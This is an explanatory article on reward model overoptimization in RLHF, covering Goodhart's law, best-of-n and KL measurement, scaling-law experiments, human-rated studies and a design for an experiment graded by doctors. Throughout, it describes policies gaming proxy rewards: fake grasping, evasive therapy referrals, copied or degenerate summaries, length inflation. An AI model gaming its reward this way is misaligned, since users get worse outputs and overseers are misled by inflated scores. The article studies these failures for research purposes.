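# Measuring reward model overoptimization with domain experts as the gold standard

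## What is reward model overoptimization, and how is it usually measured?

Reward model overoptimization occurs when a language model is optimized against an automatic score until the score keeps rising but quality levels off or falls. Developers use the score to approximate quality because judging quality directly is slow and expensive. Score and quality rise together at first, and diverge only past some point. The language model being optimized is called the policy, the automatic score is the proxy reward, and the judgment treated as the truth about quality is the gold standard.

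Overoptimization resembles overfitting, but testing on new prompts with the same score will never reveal it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes overfitting as a gap between performance on training examples and on new examples of the same task, measured with one metric. An overoptimized policy earns higher scores on both old and new prompts, but those scores no longer track what users want. Lambert's examples include long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful than shorter ones, and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise a score.

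### Two ways of optimizing against a reward model

The classic proxy reward comes from pairwise preferences. A policy writes two responses to one prompt, a human labeller picks the better response, and developers collect thousands of such choices. They then train a reward model, typically a language model with a single number as its output, to assign the higher number to the response that the labeller picked. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a labeller prefers response *a* to response *b* is

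P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(*a*) − r(*b*)))).

If *a* leads by one point, the model predicts that labellers will pick it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by three points, about 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these predictions, because they depend only on the difference between scores. A reward model is useful because developers no longer have to ask people about every output, as Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

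The simpler way to use such a model is best-of-n. The policy draws n outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. The method is still competitive with reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's April 2022 blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law*, best-of-64 beat reinforcement learning in WebGPT, a question-answering system that browsed the web.

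Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs slightly more probable. This cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps. Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. They measure this drift with the KL divergence, explained below.

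### Why selection breaks a proxy

Reward model overoptimization is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. His 1975 remark about monetary policy was later paraphrased as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law in 2018, and research on reward models mostly uses two of them, the regressional and the extremal.

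Regressional Goodhart arises whenever a proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best player, because part of what makes someone the tallest has nothing to do with skill.

Suppose that the proxy reward X̂ is the true quality X plus independent noise Z. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the OpenAI paper from which most later measurements descend, prove that when both are normally distributed, the expected quality of an output with proxy score x̂ is

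E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If quality and noise both average zero and have equal variance, an output with a proxy score of 3 has an expected quality of 1.5, so half of the apparent gain is noise. If the noise has three times the variance of quality, the expected quality is 0.75. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the item most.

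The fraction in the formula is always positive, so expected quality keeps rising with the proxy score, though more slowly than the score itself. Under these assumptions, selecting harder never lowers expected quality, so a curve that turns downward needs another explanation.

The usual explanation for overoptimization is extremal Goodhart. A reward model learns from the kinds of outputs in its training data. Strong selection favours unusual outputs, for which the relation between score and quality may no longer hold. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and optimization will then produce answers far longer than any that labellers compared.

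Some good evidence for this comes from tasks with an answer key, where the gold standard is not in doubt. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) drew answers to grade-school mathematics problems from a small Llama model and used an open reward model to choose among them. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Subtracting a penalty from the score of any response rated atypical by a separate predictor network raised accuracy on the mathematics problems at n = 512 to 81.1%. Penalizing unusual outputs thus removed most of the decline, as one would expect if those outputs were causing it.

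Harm can also occur without unfamiliar outputs. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same setup, in which the proxy is the sum of the goal and noise, with other noise distributions. With normal noise, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. If the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the highest-scoring outputs score high mainly because of very large errors, and among them the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated.

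Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always lower true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals true reward plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks outputs perfectly, so best-of-n under it cannot systematically lower true reward. For best-of-n and similar methods, Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, true reward changes direction at most once as optimization increases. It can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. Researchers have to test a given proxy to learn which of these it produces.

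### KL divergence as the amount of optimization

To plot quality against optimization, one needs a unit for the horizontal axis. The standard choice is the KL divergence between the optimized policy π and the starting policy π₀:

KL = average over outputs *y* from π of log( π(*y*) / π₀(*y*) ).

The KL is the average, over outputs sampled from the optimized policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output has become than it was at the start. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero for a policy that has not changed. The OpenAI post describes a special case in which one keeps resampling from the original policy until an output falls in some chosen set. The KL is then minus the logarithm of that set's original probability, so if the probability was 1 in 100, the KL is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

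For best-of-n the KL follows from n alone, without access to any probabilities:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the KL formula by replacing each output with its percentile *u* in the proxy ranking, so that the starting policy becomes a uniform draw between 0 and 1. The highest of n such draws has density n*u*ⁿ⁻¹. The KL is the integral of n*u*ⁿ⁻¹ log(n*u*ⁿ⁻¹) from 0 to 1, which equals log n − (n − 1)/n. This doesn't depend on the quality of the proxy, so a worthless reward model and a perfect one give the same KL at the same n.

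| n | KL (nats) | d = √KL | Same KL as keeping one output in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 6.3 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 24 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 377 |

KL divergence grows logarithmically with n, the number of samples per prompt. Once n is large, doubling it adds about 0.69 nats, and reaching 10 nats takes roughly 60,000 samples per prompt.

The formula gives an upper bound on the KL divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) refutes the common claim that it is exact, using the example of a model with only two possible outputs, each with probability one half. However many samples one draws, selection can at most return the better output every time. The true KL is then log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The approximation is good when every output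 is so improbable that the n draws will hardly ever repeat, which is usually true of paragraphs of free text but not of multiple-choice answers.

Best-of-n is also convenient to measure because a single pool of N outputs per prompt is enough to calculate the expected gold score for every n up to N. The output ranked *i*-th from the bottom by the proxy has the highest proxy score in a known fraction of all subsets of size n. Averaging the gold scores in the pool, weighted by these fractions, gives the expected gold score for that n.

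Reinforcement learning has no such formula, so researchers estimate its KL from the probabilities that the two policies assign to sampled text. Its KL also grows much faster than that of best-of-n, by about a factor of ten in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, according to Lambert's *Lecture 9*. Some of this KL doesn't raise the reward, because a policy can change in ways that the reward model ignores. KL is therefore a sound axis for one method at a time, but a best-of-n policy and a reinforcement-learning policy that are both at 6 nats shouldn't be called "equally optimized".

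Plots generally use the square root, *d* = √KL, which Gao and colleagues choose because KL behaves like a squared distance. A later result also supports this choice. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show that if gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy within a given KL of the starting policy can gain at most σ√(2·KL) on average, which is proportional to *d*.

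### The synthetic experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Before 2022, researchers had often seen overoptimization but rarely measured it carefully. Gao and colleagues made systematic measurement affordable by replacing human judgment with a synthetic gold reward model, whose scores they defined as the truth. For this they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system.

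A policy wrote pairs of responses to InstructGPT prompts, and the gold model always marked the response it scored higher as preferred. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons. The team held back 10% for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in the main runs. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to unit variance. A gold score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

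The proxy score kept climbing, and the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas describe the gold score R well:

- best-of-n: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The coefficients α and β differ by method and proxy. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial slope, or the quality gained per unit of *d* while selection is still mild, and β measures how fast that gain shrinks as optimization continues. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at *d* = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β), and quality returns to its starting value at twice the peak distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at *d* = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to n of about 1,400. Quality would return to its starting value at 25 nats, which would require an infeasibly large n. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = exp(α/β − 1). The paper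 acknowledges that this formula probably fails at the origin, where its slope is infinite, but keeps it because the alternatives tested fitted or extrapolated worse.

The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to *d*, and Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between its slope and α as regressional Goodhart, the share of selection that goes into noise. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart. That is plausible, but the fit doesn't establish it, because the fit would look the same if heavy-tailed noise were bending the curve.

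The team settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The new points followed the predicted curve. The sixtyfold increase in samples only extends *d*, the variable in the formula, from about 2.4 to 3.2, but few claims about overoptimization have been tested against an advance prediction. The reinforcement-learning formula was not tested this way, because the team chose it after seeing the full curves. They then checked that a fit to the early part of each curve extended to the rest.

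Larger proxies had smaller β, so gold scores peaked later and fell more gently. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and beyond that more data helped. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty acted like early stopping. The gold score at a given KL was the same with or without the penalty, although the authors warn that this could depend on their training settings.

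### The same design since 2022

Others have repeated the experiment with newer models. Coste and colleagues used openly available models, including a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Optimizing against a single proxy still led to overoptimization. Aouad and colleagues tested how the height of the peak depends on the number of comparisons M, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, up to 300,000 comparisons and n up to 8,192. The height grows roughly like √log M, which increases by only 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000. For their smallest proxy, log M fits about equally well, so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence that it follows a square root.

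Anthropic used a variant that does not need a larger gold model. According to Lambert, its researchers split their human preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimized a policy against the first model and scored it with the second. After about 150,000 training samples, gains in the first model's scores no longer carried over to the second's.

By 2026, the proxy is often an AI judge that scores responses against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria), and a stronger AI judge serves as the gold standard. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and had both judges grade it every 20 steps on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health questions with physician-written criteria. The gold judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy judge's score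 rose to 72%. The gold judge cost about twenty times as much per token as the proxy judge, so they used it only for periodic checks.

In all of these experiments a model supplies the gold verdicts, so they don't show whether human verdicts would produce the same curve. Gao and colleagues said they left people out because of the expense. Part of that expense comes from needing verdicts on many prompts, because the gold score on a single prompt varies erratically and the curve is smooth only on average. Their appendix gives the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, the answer the proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples it was a sentence about tornadoes, which had a far higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000 it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, the highest of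 the series.

Human judgments add further noise. Each comparison yields one preference, but the experimenter wants the probability behind it, which takes many labels to estimate accurately. Neighbouring points on the curve differ little in quality, so distinguishing them takes even more labels. The experimenter then has to repeat the process at many values of *d*, for each proxy whose coefficients they want to fit. A gold model makes labelling at this scale practical. Coste and colleagues generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored all 12.5 million with both proxy and gold model in about 700 GPU-hours. Gao and colleagues judged that collecting the corresponding human labels would be too expensive.

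## Does the synthetic curve hold when people do the grading?

An experiment with a synthetic gold reward model can show a proxy diverging from the gold model, but it can't show whether optimization also makes the gold model diverge from human judgment. Between 2020 and 2023, three research groups had human raters grade policies at several levels of optimization, though none of the groups recruited domain experts. Raters in two of the studies saw quality rise and then fall, and raters in the third saw it rise by less than the reward model predicted.

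### What the synthetic setup omits

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their design is that it leaves out one source of overoptimization, the gap between labels and what people actually intend. A labeller may pick a response that only appears to do what was asked, and a policy trained on such choices learns to produce that appearance. Their example is a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. The synthetic experiment has no such gap because there is no intent behind its labels.

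Anthropic ran into a gap of this kind while training an early assistant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe policies that urged users to seek therapy or professional help at any sign of displeasure. Crowdworkers produced the harmlessness labels by trying to provoke bad answers and then picking the more harmful of two responses. These labels trained the reward model on what to avoid, but carried little information about what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request looks like, so an evasive answer was enough to get a very high score. The labels fell short of what the researchers wanted, and a gold model trained on them would probably have given evasive answers high scores too.

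Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may be correlated. Their gold model and proxies share the GPT-3 architecture, and the proxies are trained on the gold model's labels. If both overrate confident answers, optimization will produce more of them and both scores will rise. Bai and colleagues similarly call Anthropic's split-data experiment inconclusive because its two reward models may make the same errors.

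Errors shared by the proxy and gold models make the synthetic curve look too good, but the gold model can also score outputs too low. It is a reward model trained on ordinary outputs, so its low score for a strange output is an extrapolation, and a person might disagree with it. Both the position of the peak and the steepness of the fall therefore need checking against human grades.

### Splitting the gap into steps

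Suppose that four judges compare the same optimized outputs with the same baseline outputs, and write W for the win rate according to each judge. For the proxy, W is the win rate that its scores predict. Then

W(proxy) − W(expert) = [W(proxy) − W(gold model)] + [W(gold model) − W(rater)] + [W(rater) − W(expert)].

This holds for any numbers because the middle terms cancel. It is useful because different experiments measure different brackets. The win rates below are invented.

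| Judge | Win rate of the optimized outputs | Points lost since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 80% | |
| Synthetic gold model | 79% | 1 |
| Ordinary raters | 68% | 11 |
| Domain experts | 52% | 16 |

The total gap is 28 points, but a synthetic experiment would measure only 1 of them, because the proxy copies the gold model almost perfectly. Training the proxy on more of the gold model's labels could remove that point but would not reduce the other 27. A step can also be negative. If experts recognise a terse answer as correct where ordinary raters find it thin, the expert win rate will be higher than the ordinary raters' win rate.

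In practice, raters and the people who set the task have differed widely in their judgments of quality. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, report that an earlier OpenAI summarization project produced summaries that the labellers rated highly but the researchers considered fairly poor. The labellers had favoured summaries that copied text from the source, and the model learned to copy. The researchers were not domain experts in the sense used here, but the labels were supposed to capture their idea of quality.

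### Summaries of Reddit posts: a rise and a fall

Stiennon and colleagues responded by supervising their labellers closely. They hired the labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, trained them on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest. On one subset of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%, ±4 points).

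The task was to summarize a Reddit post in fewer than 48 tokens, or roughly 35 words. To trace the curve, the team used PPO to train policies against a single reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, varying the KL penalty so that some policies stayed near the starting policy and others moved far from it. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters.

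Quality rose under light optimization and then fell with further optimization. Labellers first preferred the policies less than the reward model predicted, and eventually preferred those with lower predicted quality. This is the clearest evidence that the curve has the same shape with human graders as with synthetic ones.

However, the curve extends far past the team's final policies, which were at 14 and 18 nats. The summaries printed in the paper come from a policy at 250 nats. Most of them accuse somebody of being stubborn, contain a row of three question marks and end with a plea such as "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues note that they still convey the rough gist of the post. Any literate rater would mark them down, so the collapse is weak evidence of how well ordinary raters detect subtler damage.

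The paper's error bars show one standard error, so a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. The text does not give the number of policies on the curve or the number of judgments per policy. The reward model was an earlier version, trained on about three quarters of the final data. The eventual decline is therefore better established than the location of the peak.

Labellers also graded best-of-n summaries for n up to 2,048, a KL of about 6.6 nats. The summaries were chosen either by one of three reward models or by ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. Summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked in quality earlier, and at a much lower win rate, than those chosen by any of the reward models. When best-of-n and PPO reached the same average reward, labellers found their summaries similar in quality, although the PPO policy had the higher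 KL. This fits the earlier warning against comparing methods by KL.

Optimized outputs are also harder to grade. Two labellers agreed on 70.8% (±2.6) of pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model and 60.4% (±5.9) of pairs from the optimized model of the same size, though this difference could be chance. Agreement between the largest reward model and the labellers fell from 69.7% to 62.3%, with errors of one to two points, so this drop is much less likely to be chance. Two outputs from an optimized policy tend to be close in quality, so each judgment carries less information.

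### AlpacaFarm: which simulated raters reproduce the decline?

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested simulated raters against human ones. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, on 10,000 instructions and collected preferences on another 10,000 from crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They gave 34 candidates a 25-question test and kept the 16 who agreed with the team's answers more than 70% of the time, though the paper's limitations section gives the number as 13. They measured win rates on 805 instructions against text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model.

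The team optimized policies with PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which fine-tunes the policy on its own best-of-n outputs. They plotted win rate against the average proxy reward instead of KL. When people provided both the labels and the grades, win rates rose and then fell.

They then replaced the people in two ways. The first used a single GPT-4 prompt for both the training labels and the final grades. The second used a pool of 13 simulated raters, built from several models and prompts, with 25% of the training labels flipped at random. The noisy pool reproduced the decline, but win rates kept rising with the single GPT-4 rater. That rater also placed best-of-1,024 well above PPO, whereas people preferred PPO.

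This happened even though GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human raters about as often as another person did, roughly two thirds of the time. A simulated rater can therefore match people on individual comparisons and still produce a curve of the wrong shape. Dubois and colleagues suspect the difference is consistency. Inconsistent labels make a worse proxy, which is easier to overoptimize. They measured how often a rater departs from the majority of three verdicts from the same source, and the rate was 0.35 for people, 0.43 for the noisy pool and 0.10 for GPT-4.

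That explanation is plausible, and a further test supports it. The decline was strongest with both the pool and the flipped labels, and it seemed to persist with flipped labels alone. But the main comparison changes the labels and the grader together, so a policy trained on GPT-4's labels and graded by GPT-4 could keep improving either because the proxy is better or because the grader shares the proxy's errors.

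The same study also allows a rough comparison between simulated judges and human raters. According to the simulated judges, PPO training on the noisy simulated labels raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%. Human graders gave the best policy trained this way a win rate of 43%, against 44% for the starting policy. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain why the ten-point gain didn't appear with human graders. Under human grading, PPO on GPT-4's labels reached 50%, and PPO on human labels reached 55%.

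For best-of-n, the human figures show a plateau. The win rate was 51% at n = 16 and 50.7% at n = 1,024, despite 64 times as many samples per prompt. If the errors of two such points are independent, their difference has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a real rise or fall of three points could easily go unnoticed. The text doesn't give the number of points on each curve.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers: a shortfall without a decline

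Bai and colleagues say the direct way to test a reward model is to have crowdworkers compare checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved during training. They did this for their final 52-billion-parameter assistants. At each turn of a conversation, a worker saw one response from each of two models and picked the better one. The team converted these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players, and compared them with the scores the reward model predicted.

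The assistants improved substantially during training, with no reported decline, but by much less than predicted. In a separate best-of-n test at n = 1, 4, 16 and 64, larger n was clearly better throughout. This test ended at about 3.2 nats, so performance could still peak beyond that. Bai and colleagues estimated the Elo scores and their errors by maximum likelihood, but they give no numerical errors in the text for either curve. They also discarded comparisons in which the worker was unsure, which tends to exaggerate the measured differences.

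Overoptimization does not explain all of the shortfall. The reward model's predictions came from single responses to existing conversations, whereas the workers held whole conversations with the models under test. When the team used the reward model to score the workers' conversations, a significant part of the gap disappeared. Another part may come from adding up score differences. If the reward model puts checkpoint A 2 points ahead of B and B 2 points ahead of C, A's implied 4-point lead over C means a 98% win rate, which may be too high even if both smaller leads are accurate. Either effect can look like a failure of the reward model in an experiment that compares proxy and human scores on different outputs.

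### Why these raters don't settle the expert case

In all three studies, the graders came from the same workforce as the people whose labels trained the proxy. Dubois and colleagues used one group of crowdworkers for both jobs. At Anthropic, comparisons between models were also used to train the reward model. Such graders can detect where the proxy has failed to learn their preferences, but they will miss errors in those preferences.

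The model of regressional Goodhart from the previous section shows how much this can hide. Let the proxy score be Q + S + Z, where Q is quality as an expert would judge it, S is an error that the graders share with the original labellers, and Z is the proxy's own noise. Assume that the three are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and that their variances are 1, 1 and 0.1. Ordinary raters perceive Q + S. For an output with a proxy score of 3, the expected values are

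- according to ordinary raters: 3 × (1 + 1)/2.1 = 2.86
- according to experts: 3 × 1/2.1 = 1.43.

Ordinary raters would confirm 95% of the apparent gain, and experts less than half. More labels from the same workforce would shrink Z. With unlimited labels, raters would confirm the whole gain, but experts would still confirm only half. As before, quality keeps rising in this model, and it could fall only if the errors were heavy-tailed or the outputs unfamiliar.

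There is evidence that human raters and reward models share errors. Bai and colleagues didn't expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that the workers often preferred responses with broken web links. On about 320 comparisons, workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed only 63% of the time, though the researchers suspected that this sample was unrepresentative. On a test question about US presidential elections, their reward model strongly favoured a fluent answer that put the total number of electors at 270 over an honest admission of ignorance. The correct total is 538, and 270 is the number needed to win. Someone who knows the subject would catch this error, but a rater who judges by tone and detail might well make the same choice as the reward model.

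Human grading can expose a reward model's bias toward length when the raters have less of that bias themselves. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether their reward model favoured the improved version. When the edit made the summary shorter, the largest reward model favoured it 62.6% of the time and human evaluators 76.4%. The crowdworkers in AlpacaFarm, by contrast, tended to prefer longer outputs. Best-of-16 increased the average response from 278 to 570 characters, and the win rate doesn't measure how much of the added text was useful. These raters also placed the 7-billion-parameter PPO policy slightly above ChatGPT, with win rates of 55.1% and 52.9%. Dubois and colleagues attribute this to the fact that they asked ChatGPT for short answers. When they removed the limit, a similar set of simulated judges gave ChatGPT 89% and the PPO policy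 44%.

How much experts' grades differ from crowdworkers' should depend on the task. Anyone can check a summary of a Reddit post about a broken fridge against the post itself, so an expert would probably add little. A crowdworker can't do the same for a medical answer or a translation from a language they can't read. The best example of a decline in human ratings comes from Reddit summarization, where expertise matters least.

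No newer human-rated curve appears to have replaced these three. The 2026 curves from Aouad and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues both use a model as the grader. The full curves rated by people still come from policies built in 2023 or earlier, whose mistakes were easier for an ordinary reader to spot than those of current systems.

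## How is an expert-graded overoptimization experiment run?

An expert-graded experiment uses the same design as the human-rated studies, but with domain experts as the graders. Researchers optimize a policy against a proxy reward to increasing degrees. Experts compare the outputs from each level of optimization with a common baseline, and the researchers plot the experts' verdicts beside the proxy's predictions.

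In a hypothetical example, a team has a policy that answers patients' written medical questions. The team trained its reward model on comparisons in which members of the public picked the answer they found more helpful. It plans to deploy best-of-16 and wants to know whether doctors also find the selected answers better.

### From frozen models to graded answers

The team first freezes the policy, the reward model and the sampling settings. If someone retrains the reward model halfway through, the later points belong to a different curve. Sampling settings can matter too. Bai and colleagues got ratings that were closer together than in one of their earlier experiments, and the main difference they name is that they had stopped using top-p sampling, which discards improbable next tokens.

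Next the team collects held-out prompts, say 200 patient questions that were not used to train either model. The questions should resemble those the deployed system will receive, because a reward model that scores answers about colds accurately may misjudge answers about drug interactions. The team uses the same 200 questions at every level of optimization, so that differences in question difficulty don't affect the comparison.

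The team then chooses which values of n to test, in this case 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024. These go well past the planned 16 because a decline too small to detect at 16 may be obvious at 1,024, and because somebody may later want to raise n. The team draws 1,024 answers to each question once, then takes the highest-scoring of the first 4, of the first 16, and so on. A quarter of the time, the same answer scores highest among the first 16 and the first 64, so it only needs to be graded once for both.

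For reinforcement learning, the ladder of policies can be checkpoints from one run, including the starting policy, or the results of separate runs with different KL penalties. Spacing them by measured KL is better than spacing them by penalty. When Stiennon and colleagues halved the penalty coefficient from 0.10 to 0.05 with the same reward model, the KL rose from 3.8 to 19 nats.

The graders are doctors who treat the conditions in question and supplied none of the reward model's labels. The team should teach them the interface and the meaning of each criterion, but leave medical judgments to them. Stiennon and colleagues kept only labellers who agreed with the researchers often enough, which made sense because the researchers' judgment defined the task. Applying the same filter to doctors would let the researchers' medical opinions decide who counts as an expert.

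Doctors see a question and two unlabelled answers. One comes from the ladder, and the other is a baseline, a single fresh output from the starting policy. Doctors don't see n or the proxy score. Software randomizes which answer appears on the left and mixes all levels within each session, so that fatigue doesn't affect one level more than the others. Each doctor also grades answers from every level, because a strict doctor who graded only one level could lower its score.

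Stiennon and colleagues had labellers write down what they took a summary to mean before seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities that the post would have cleared up. Similarly, a doctor could write down what a good answer must contain before reading either candidate.

The doctor then picks the answer that the patient should receive, with ties counting as half a win for each side. Next, the doctor grades medical accuracy, completeness and clarity separately. Every level is tested against the same baseline, so a 60% win rate at n = 4 can be compared directly with a 64% win rate at n = 16.

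### Putting the proxy and the doctors on one scale

The doctors' judgments give a win rate, while the reward model gives scores with no natural unit. The Bradley–Terry formula given earlier puts both on one scale by converting the selected answer's score minus the baseline answer's score into the probability that a labeller prefers the selected answer.

The team calculates this probability for each question and then averages the 200 results. Averaging the score differences first gives a different and usually more extreme answer. Suppose the selected answers to three questions lead by 0, 1 and 5 points. The probabilities are 50%, 73% and 99%, which average 74%. The average lead is 2 points, which converts to 88%. A team that averaged the leads first would therefore find a shortfall of 14 percentage points even if the doctors agreed with the reward model perfectly.

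The conversion also assumes the reward model is calibrated, meaning that when it predicts a 75% chance that labellers will prefer an answer, they pick that answer about 75% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident. Gao and colleagues corrected miscalibration by multiplying a proxy's scores by a constant chosen to fit held-out labels.

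The medical team should fit this constant to held-out labels from the public. If the team used the doctors' grades, the correction would remove part of the disagreement that the experiment is meant to measure.

Score differences from a translation metric or an AI judge with a rubric can't be read as Bradley–Terry log-odds until someone fits a scaling constant. Counting how often the proxy scores the selected answer above the baseline can't replace this fit for best-of-n, because the count doesn't depend on the proxy's quality. The highest-scoring of n draws outscores one further draw with probability n/(n + 1), or 94% at n = 16, even if the proxy assigns scores at random.

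Even after calibration, the prediction describes members of the public, and doctors may be more or less consistent than the public. If doctors agree with one another more, the same improvement in quality will produce a more lopsided win rate in their judgments. The direction of the doctors' curve is therefore better evidence than the exact gap between the two curves.

### Elo ratings between checkpoints

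A common baseline works poorly once most levels beat it easily, because win rates of 96% and 97% are hard to tell apart. The alternative is to compare checkpoints with one another and fit an Elo rating to each. A checkpoint that leads another by Δ Elo points has an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

The Elo formula is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units. One point of reward corresponds to 400/ln 10 (about 174) Elo points, so the team can plot predicted and observed ratings on the same axis.

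Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, give a worked example, with GPT-4o standing in for human graders. They compared seven policies: a starting model and two checkpoints from each of three training methods. After each comparison of A with B, they adjusted A's rating by

R′(A) = R(A) + K · (observed win rate − expected win rate),

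where K sets the size of the adjustment.

Under ordinary PPO, the rating went from 1178 at the start to 1182 at step 79 and 1164 at step 158, while the proxy reward kept rising. The step-79 and step-158 checkpoints won 50.8% and 46.8% of direct comparisons with the starting model. These differences are small, and the initial rise could easily be noise, although Dai and colleagues call the later drop severe.

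In this example, the final ratings imply that the step-158 checkpoint should beat the starting model 48.0% of the time, a little more often than it did. Elo fits one number per checkpoint to all the pairings at once, so the win rate it implies for a given pair can differ from the observed one. If doctors preferred a late checkpoint to a middle one, the middle one to the starting model, and the starting model to the late one, no set of ratings could represent all three preferences. The team should therefore also report the direct win rates against the starting model.

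### Controls

The lowest level of the ladder, n = 1, is a control. Its answer is chosen at random from the same pool, so doctors should prefer it to the baseline answer half the time. If they prefer it 56% of the time in a large sample, something other than selection is helping the ladder answers, such as a formatting difference or a fault in the shuffling, and would also inflate the results at every other level.

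The experiment should control for length because a reward model may select longer answers and doctors may prefer them for their length alone. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted labellers' choices from which two policies were compared and the log ratio of the summaries' lengths. They then set the log ratio to zero to estimate the win rate at equal length. This lowered their policies' win rates against human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, leaving the largest policy at about 65%. Length explained roughly a third of that policy's advantage over a supervised model of the same size.

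A simpler method is to select only among answers within, say, 10% of the baseline's length, though this changes the policy under test. Either method can overcorrect. An answer may be longer because it includes a warning the patient needs, and removing the effect of length then removes a real improvement. The team should report win rates with and without the adjustment.

The team mixes in answers written by experienced doctors, unlabelled like the rest, to test whether the graders can recognise quality in this format. If the graders rarely prefer these answers to the baseline, a flat curve may only mean that they are skimming.

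This control depends on the human work being good, which the team has to verify. On news articles, Stiennon and colleagues' labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to the professionally written highlights that researchers use as reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases where the preference was strong and found that the highlights left out a key point in 13 and contained information that wasn't in the article in 10. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose model conversations, and crowdworkers preferred the AI's responses about 57% of the time. That could mean the AI wrote better or that the crowdworkers missed what the writers did well. In the medical experiment, a second group of doctors should vet the human answers beforehand.

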